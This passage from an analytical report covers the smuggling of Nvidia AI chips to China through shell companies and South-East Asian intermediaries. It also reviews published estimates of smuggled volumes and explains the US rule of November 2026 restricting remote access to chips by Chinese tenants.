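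Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips on behalf of a Hong Kong logistics firm, and agreed that the inspectors should be told not to mention China. When federal officers detained some equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released.

That detail shows that the authorities held some of the goods before the case became public. They eventually seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. American officers can search a warehouse in Texas or New Jersey with a warrant and stop a container at the port, whereas a Commerce Department officer visiting Company-1 in South-East Asia depends on cooperation. This may be why so much less of the Gatekeeper order reached its destination, although Hsu also seems to have run short of money.

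Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that on the day the Justice Department announced the operation, President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of the two smuggled models, to approved customers in China. His decision led to the licence policy of January 2026, described in the first section. The change doesn't excuse Hsu, who had no licence. But if enough Chinese companies can buy the H200 legally, smugglers will have more reason to concentrate on Blackwell chips, which those companies can't buy legally.

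### Orders that never arrived

Some schemes fail much earlier. Gerut describes the case of Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom US authorities arrested in March 2026. In October 2023 English allegedly placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The three allegedly invented end users in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

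The evidence includes messages between Kelly and Zheng. Kelly allegedly sent Zheng a draft pitch that mentioned buyers in China, and Zheng told him to remove the mention of China. Kelly replied that they had already shared these details with other people. The court records now include screenshots of a conversation between the two men that, Zheng wrote, nobody could use as evidence.

Prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, and sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one containing ten supercomputers with H100 chips and the other containing 50 H200 chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los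 Angeles in October 2026 on charges of smuggling over $300 million worth of servers to China. If proven, that would be almost twice the amount in Gatekeeper.

The failed Thai order suggests that sellers' checks work at least some of the time. It's hard to say how often, because a seller that turns away a suspicious customer may never find out whether the suspicion was right, and the customer can try another seller. The arrests came almost two and a half years after that order, so current charges are little help in estimating how much smuggling is happening now.

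### How a shell company makes an order look lawful

Company-1 allegedly lied about where the servers would end up. A buyer can also lie about who controls it, even if it gives the true destination. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company abroad if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the data centre is in Malaysia. A company headquartered in Singapore could buy the same chips without a licence until November 2026, when BIS began to require one for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

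Suppose a Chinese group owns a data-centre company in Singapore. An American server maker needs a licence to supply the company and probably won't get one. The group then transfers its shares to a new Singapore holding company with no visible link to China. If the group has really given up control, the next order is lawful without a licence. If it secretly still makes the decisions, the order still needs one. The company's registration papers can be identical in both cases, like the papers for the two kinds of steel coil in the first section.

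Whether the seller is also at fault depends on what it knew, so investigators need evidence about two companies. The evidence against the seller will mostly be in its internal emails.

Finding out who controls a company also doesn't show where its chips are, since a company with a secret Chinese parent may keep them all in Malaysia and a locally owned one may ship them all to Shenzhen.

### Megaspeed

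Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was spun off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of a New York Times investigation. In November 2023 its shares passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, one of its executives, to a newly founded company in Singapore. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that this happened three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on companies headquartered in China. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

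At that time Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, enough for about 25 servers at the price in the Thai order. Then Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, became its main customer, lenders and investors provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed bought huge numbers of chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion for 2022–2025. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, gives a much higher figure.

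A buyer with no track record and a new owner, created just after a rule made the old arrangement risky, is close to a standard warning sign, but it doesn't prove that Megaspeed was a front. New data-centre companies often have little money of their own and borrow against a contract with a large customer, and a company may lawfully reorganise because the rules have changed. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

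Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling mainly because its chip imports don't match its data centres. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the sites, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. US officials also noticed that the imports didn't match the size of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed, Tom's Hardware reports. Officials can make this comparison without entering the building, because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a one-megawatt site can run at most 100 servers, or 800 chips. If 20,000 chips are missing, either there is another 25 megawatts of data centre somewhere, the chips are in storage, or someone else has them.

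Any of those explanations could be true. Megaspeed also used data centres in Indonesia, and new servers can sit in boxes for months while builders finish a site. The gap is good evidence that chips weren't where Nvidia expected them, but it can't show that they went to China.

Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found no evidence of violations. The replicas in the Supermicro case weaken this argument because they showed how little an inspection may prove.

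Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the Commerce Department noticed what it called suspicious activity involving Megaspeed in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month. Federal agents then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, who left the company that August. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore had opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025.

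The press reported on the Megaspeed case in late 2025, but the US government didn't publicly confirm the investigation until 16 November 2026. By then it had become a scandal, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). US officials reportedly suspect her of passing information to Beijing. He says he never gave her confidential information, and the Chinese embassy calls the allegations groundless. In their joint statement, the two departments said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred", according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

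After Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire, possibly including Aivres, a Californian server maker that had been one of its main suppliers. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese company on the US Entity List.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Export controls don't stop Aivres from buying Nvidia's best chips, because a sale from one Californian company to another isn't an export, even if the buyer's parent is in China. The October 2023 rule on headquarters covers Chinese-owned companies in countries such as Singapore or Germany, but not those in the US, such as Aivres in San Jose.

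At least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported in late November. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company owned by Yuxing InfoTech of Shenzhen. It is an Nvidia preferred partner with priority access to chips and technical support, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), and US authorities have not accused it or its parent of any violation. Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as domestic in its public filings, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026).

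The other is Aivres, which dropped Inspur's name after the United States put companies in the Inspur group on the Entity List in March 2023. The listing didn't cover Aivres. Kommersant cites a New York Times finding that Aivres exported about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The recipients were Megaspeed and Aolani, a Malaysian company, both of which provide cloud services to Chinese companies.

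Aivres exports servers when it ships them to Malaysia, so the controls apply. But before November 2026 it needed no licence if the recipient had its headquarters in Singapore. A chip could therefore go from Nvidia to a Chinese-owned company in California, and then to a company in Malaysia that Chinese owners might secretly control, without anyone having to apply for a licence at either step, so BIS had no application to examine. The whole chain was lawful if Megaspeed's declared ownership was genuine and the chips stayed in Malaysia.

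McGuire calls the exemption for Chinese firms in the United States a loophole. It certainly is one when those firms resell the chips, as some have done, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The case for calling it a loophole is weaker if the chips stay in California, where American officials can inspect them and a court can order their seizure, although someone in China could still use them over a network.

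After Gatekeeper, Arnold & Porter advised companies to find out who will use the chips, even when the buyer is American. Sellers can do this voluntarily, but the law doesn't stop them from filling an order after they have correctly identified the buyer as Chinese-owned.

### What trade records show

The cases so far began when investigators or journalists looked into particular companies. C4ADS instead searched trade data and Chinese government records for the chips themselves. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of a single server.

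It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without the usual credentials sold them the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

These amounts are tiny compared with the $510 million in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, which is plausible because its method detects a shipment only if someone wrote the chip's name on a customs form. The method would have missed the chips that Gong's associates allegedly declared as generic computer parts.

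The people who did name the chips may have seen no reason to hide them. US export controls aren't part of Vietnamese or Indian law, and Malaysia only began requiring permits to export American AI chips in July 2025. Chinese procurement rules require universities to publish their purchases, but a private AI company in Hangzhou publishes no such records. The records therefore show which routes exist and that small buyers use them as well as large ones, but they can't be used to estimate the total.

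### From "no evidence" to Huang's testimony

Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* quotes Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who says Nvidia spent years insisting there was no evidence of chip smuggling. After the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, Nvidia argued that diversion was "a losing proposition" because it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, replied that nobody would attempt schemes like this unless Chinese technology companies were desperate for advanced chips.

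Miller's reply is more convincing. Buyers who get no support may pay less for servers or have more trouble running them, but if the indictment is right, Chinese buyers still bought more than half a billion dollars' worth of them in about three weeks.

Nvidia went further on Megaspeed, saying as late as November 2026 that investigators had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the claims of diversion the year before, China Money Network reports. On 3 December, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). But he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them.

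Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors. Huang answered that he had not lied, because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Senator Mike Rounds asked why, in that case, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said that when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, it got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look at some of the boxes.

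That answer is hard to reconcile with "debunked", because a company worried enough to stop selling had good reason to call the matter unresolved. Still, a responsible seller should stop sales when it has a suspicion, and a few closed boxes don't prove smuggling.

Huang's narrower claim, that Nvidia never knowingly sold to a smuggler, may well be true, but outsiders can't test it without Nvidia's internal records, which the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wants the company to preserve. Nvidia gets paid wherever the chip ends up, and a seller that knows less faces less liability. To counter this, the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors must prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

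McGuire sees this as, at the least, a massive compliance failure and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. Huang told the senators that he couldn't be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. He pledged to share information about possible diversion and pointed to new software that helps locate chips. The senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he didn't give them a number.

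## How many chips have been smuggled, and how reliable are the estimates?

Nobody has counted the chips that smugglers have brought into China. Jensen Huang first acknowledged the smuggling in his Senate testimony in December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The published totals come from outside researchers, who extrapolate from known cases.

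The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. The paper estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

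The figure is a blend of two estimates, one starting from chips that went missing outside China and the other from chips on sale inside China.

### Chips that went missing

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, so these two make up about nine-tenths of the total.

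Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes that reporting in general is about 80% accurate. Then it divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, which it puts at about 25%:

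$$\text{total smuggled} = \frac{\text{alleged total} \times \text{share that holds up}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

At the midpoint of each range, the Supermicro case contributes about 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other ten cases 30,000. These total 191,000, or 153,000 after the 80% correction. Dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's own median is about 530,000 because it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input many times and records the spread of results.

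The Megaspeed figure has become more doubtful since April. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the missing chips in additional warehouses, but didn't say how many (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The rough calculation of 610,000 falls to about 430,000 if none of the 50,000 missing chips went to China, and rises to 790,000 if all of them did.

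### A detection rate borrowed from fraud

The detection rate matters far more than Megaspeed. With the same 153,000 documented H100-equivalents, the total would be:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 33% | 464,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The total is eight times as high at 10% as at 80%. Epoch AI's 90% range for this half of the model is 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same as the range in the table, so most of the uncertainty seems to come from this input. The input's range isn't entirely clear either, because the main text gives 10–80% and a note gives 10–60%.

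Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's figure of 25% draws on estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling, which seems right, because chip smugglers also rely on false paperwork and leave records such as invoices and bank transfers.

Tax authorities can estimate how much fraud they normally miss by auditing returns at random. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, makes a similar estimate for companies, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen's former clients came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The paper concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. No similar event has exposed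 a broad sample of chip buyers to extra scrutiny.

The true rate may be lower than 25%. Unlike tax inspectors, who can demand a company's books, American investigators can't search a data centre in Shenzhen. Cases also take time to become public. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors announced the indictment, so other schemes from 2025 may still have been under investigation when Epoch AI compiled its list.

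On the other hand, the fraud rates are based on the number of cases, while the model requires a share of chips. A company that orders $2.5 billion worth of servers is much easier to notice than a student with six chips. If investigators have found most of the giant schemes, they could know about most of the smuggled chips even if they missed nearly all the small schemes.

A later report suggests that Epoch AI's twelve cases don't include all the largest smuggling operations. According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies, more than in all twelve cases combined. The claim is unproven and may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, but if even half of those chips were smuggled and aren't already counted, the low detection rates in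 the table look more plausible than the high ones.

### Why detection is easier than interception

Detecting a shipment means finding out about it, even years later, while intercepting it means stopping it on the way, which is much harder. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers with about $13 million worth of AI chips, declared as computer parts. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, of servers declared as electric components. Company-1's orders were worth about a hundred times as much as the two seizures combined.

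A smuggler who keeps going has to succeed every time, while investigators need to succeed only once. They can then use the smuggler's messages, invoices and bank records to reconstruct earlier shipments. Suppose many smugglers each plan 50 shipments, officials catch 2% of shipments at random, and anyone they catch has to stop. The chance that a given smuggler gets caught at some point is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

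If the records reveal all earlier shipments by the people who were caught, officials detect about 43% of all shipments, even though they intercepted only 2%. So a detection rate of 25% isn't absurdly high for a trade in which seizures are rare, though it would be too high if people smuggled only once.

It also means that a high detection rate wouldn't show that the controls work. In this example, 98% of the shipments still arrive.

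### Counting what Chinese resellers sell

Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by how many chips each one sells. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so resellers advertise, and journalists can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, but its reporters spoke to only 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips, but its reporters spoke to only 11. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

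The model assumes 38 to 150 resellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. It assumes each sells roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI raised the upper end for April–July 2025, when Nvidia couldn't sell its H20 in China, because the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered the country in that period, nearly $400 million of it through one seller.

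If 75 resellers each sold 1,600 chips in 2024, roughly the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, they would have sold 120,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through resellers and the rest go directly to the companies that use them, which raises the total to about 146,000. The simulated average is likely to be higher because a few very large resellers can sell more chips than dozens of small ones.

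For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The true figure could easily be lower, because sellers may advertise chips they don't have and several brokers may offer the same servers. It could also be higher, because journalists may not hear about private deals.

### Combining the two

Epoch AI then averages the two estimates draw by draw, giving more weight to the first because court documents contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000. Despite the weighting, this is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 because both distributions include some very high values that raise the average.

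Averaging also narrows the range. The combined range starts at 290,000, while the two separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. This is reasonable if the errors are independent, because when one estimate is too low, the other will usually be higher. But five of the twelve alleged cases also appear in the evidence on resale, and some of the servers the Financial Times described may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The combined range is therefore probably too narrow, and a total of around 200,000 can't be ruled out.

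Smuggled chips' share of China's computing power is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35% of the computing power inside China at the median, 19% at the lower end of the range and 57% at the upper end.

Smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s make up a third of China's AI computing power, which is a large share because the controls are supposed to limit that power. They make up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which fits Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

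### Three estimates with overlapping evidence

Two other estimates seem to support Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They modelled small shell companies that buy from resellers abroad, and larger front companies that run real data centres but send some of their chips to China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, added an estimate for 2025.

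| Estimate | Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | chips | 140,000 | – | – | about 17,500–780,000 |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is the CNAS figure. Epoch AI took its 2024 number of resellers and their typical sales from CNAS, so an error there would affect all three totals. CNAS and Epoch AI also rely on some of the same press reports, including one about a broker who handled 2,400 H100s for $120 million. For 2025, both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI use the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report. The Supermicro news alone raised ChinaTalk's median for that year from 240,000 to 312,000.

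Much of the remaining difference comes from converting chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips in CNAS's 2024 figure as 140,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that they equal only about 103,000 because many were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does. Epoch AI's two-year total is 23% higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined when measured in chips, but 47% higher than ChinaTalk's total when measured in computing power.

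ChinaTalk also estimated China's total computing power from the demand side, by working out how much Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The result, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents including rented chips, nearly matches its supply-side total. But this doesn't confirm the smuggling estimate, because smuggled chips are only 16% of that total, and halving or doubling them would still leave it well within the supply estimate's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Later figures based on Epoch AI's database of who owns AI chips don't confirm Epoch's smuggling estimate either, because the database already includes it.

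### A check from customs records

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has to deceive officials in Malaysia but has little reason to deceive Chinese customs.

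At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were smuggled, this single route carried more than the corrected total of 153,000 for the twelve cases. That fits Epoch AI's range and makes a very small total less likely.

But trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Chinese customs may record a server as Malaysian because it was made there, while Malaysia records the same server as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also not contain controlled chips. The gap is good evidence that something large is missing from the Malaysian records, but it can't show how many chips were smuggled.

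### What happened in 2026, and what would settle the number

The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, and the other two stop at the end of 2025. Smuggling may have fallen since then, because prosecutors broke up several large networks and the United States began to license the H200 for China. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026, a small fraction of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025. Legal sales have therefore probably not reduced demand for smuggled chips by much. The Malaysian seizures show that smuggling continued, but they don't show how many chips were smuggled.

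Checking a random sample of chips would help show how many have been smuggled without being detected, which more indictments would not. Suppose Nvidia and the server makers had records of 500,000 controlled chips delivered to South-East Asia, and BIS picked 1,000 serial numbers at random. If the owners couldn't account for 80 of them, then probably between 6% and 10% of all the chips delivered to the region would be missing, or about 30,000 to 50,000. Investigators would still have to trace the missing chips, since some might be in storage or in another permitted country, but the range would be far narrower than the present one.

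Grunewald and Fist recommend two measures that would make such a sample possible. Companies would notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip, and Nvidia and its competitors would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. A signal from the chip would be better evidence than a warehouse visit, because an inspector may be counting replicas.

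## Can Chinese firms rent the computing power they may not buy?

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which is much simpler than smuggling them and was mostly lawful until November 2026. A company in Hangzhou, for example, can sign a contract with a data-centre operator in Malaysia, receive login details and run its software on the operator's servers.

A tenant with this kind of remote access can do almost everything with a chip that an owner can. It uploads its data, trains an AI model and downloads the result, while the chip stays in Malaysia. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry to China in a little over two hours. Training data can take up more space. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia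 with 80 terabytes of it on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there.

### Why renting wasn't exporting

The American definition of an export is older than the modern internet and is based on the movement of goods, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2009 BIS applied this definition to cloud computing in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about the rules. It concluded that a company providing computing capacity is not the exporter when its customer exports data produced with that capacity. In 2014 BIS added that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, as long as they don't download it.

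These opinions still stood after BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. The new controls could keep a chip out of China, but they generally didn't stop a Chinese company from using the same chip elsewhere. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties even though it has been on the Entity List since 2019, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

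BIS set out one important exception in May 2025. It warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data-centre company would train AI models for firms headquartered in China, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Such a use is hard to prove, because a model that summarises customer complaints can also summarise intercepted messages, and the supplier will rarely learn which it does. BIS also told sellers to check a customer's ultimate parent and to scrutinise data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI computing equipment, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*.

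### Alibaba, ByteDance and their landlords

Alibaba's arrangement with Megaspeed is the best-known rental case. Investigators are looking into Megaspeed's ownership and missing chips, but renting chips to Alibaba could be lawful even if the smuggling suspicions are correct. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *MegaSpeed*, a review for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, identify Alibaba as the primary customer and describe a massive building programme across Malaysia. They could not get access to test any Megaspeed cloud service, which would fit a company that works mainly for one large tenant. The Straits Times has also reported a financing link between the two companies, allegedly for buying Nvidia servers. A tenant that helps to pay for the chips and then uses most of them is close to being their owner, but the controls were based mainly on who received the hardware.

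ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, made a similar arrangement with Aolani Cloud, which bought its servers from Aivres, the Chinese-owned company in California. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, the plan involved about 500 Blackwell systems containing 36,000 B200 chips. Aolani said at the time that it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, so the $2.5 billion plan would have made it some 25 times larger. Renting gave ByteDance better chips than any Chinese company could lawfully have bought for a data centre in China, because Blackwell was still under the presumption of denial.

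Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their main language models, Qwen and Doubao, in South-East Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese operators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. The practice grew after Washington restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, and a Singaporean operator quoted by Fudzilla called it "all legally compliant". Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators are also expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). But since October 2023 they have needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere, so leasing from a non-Chinese operator was more useful.

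Nobody has published a reliable total for rented chips. BIS didn't quantify them when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The ByteDance plan alone covers 36,000 B200s, or about 90,000 H100-equivalents at 2.5 for each B200. That is roughly a seventh of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. It isn't clear, though, how much of the ByteDance order Aolani installed.

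### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. One of its two main parts concerns the tenants of data centres anywhere in the world, and the other concerns chips going to five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes both in detail.

Under the first part, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including Russia, Iran and China, which here includes Hong Kong. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese.

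"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the measure that the chip rules also use for single chips. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

An operator can rent out up to 757 of them without a licence. That is about 95 servers, which draw roughly one megawatt. With B200s the limit is around 300 chips, and the ByteDance plan would be about 120 times the limit.

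The limit appears to apply to the combined computing power rented to all tenants from the listed countries. If an operator rents 700 H100s to Alibaba, the total is 11.1 million TPP. Renting another 100 to ByteDance raises it to 12.7 million, which is over the limit. Read literally, the rule then covers every advanced chip destined for that data centre, including chips for other customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep the computing power for Chinese customers separate.

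The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the tenants are. The rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports. The exemption doesn't seem to cover the first part, so an American cloud company would still need a licence for a Malaysian data centre with too many Chinese tenants.

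The two parts lead to quite different results in cases that look similar:

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Singaporean operator orders 100 H100s for local customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company orders 100 H100s for its data centre in Singapore, which has no Chinese tenants | No, but the sale must appear in a monthly report |
| A German operator that rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies orders 100 more for German ones | No |
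| A German operator that rents 5,000 H100s to Chinese companies orders 100 more for German ones | Yes, because of the tenants |
| A Malaysian operator moves 1,000 H100s it already has from a local tenant to a Chinese one | Yes, because the use has changed |
| A data centre in California rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Apparently not, because the chips never leave the US |

American export rules can cover the Malaysian operator even though no chip moves, because they count a change in what an item is used for as a transfer within a foreign country. The new rule applies this to a data centre that starts serving too many Chinese tenants, even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. BIS also extended US controls to foreign-made servers containing these chips, although foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts are often exempt.

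The "knowledge" standard is the usual one in export law, so deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership.

Data centres that were already serving these customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period.

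### What a tenant can do with 757 chips

The threshold is high enough for useful work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the main training of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same computing speed as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s. The figure leaves out failed attempts and earlier experiments, and the strongest models of 2026 need far more computing power. But a university or a start-up could still do a lot without needing a licence.

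A larger company might rent 750 H100s from each of ten operators, giving it 7,500 without any operator exceeding the limit. BIS partly anticipated this by adding together "linked data centres", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A big training run usually needs such links because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If the customer connects the ten sites, the rule probably counts them as one data centre.

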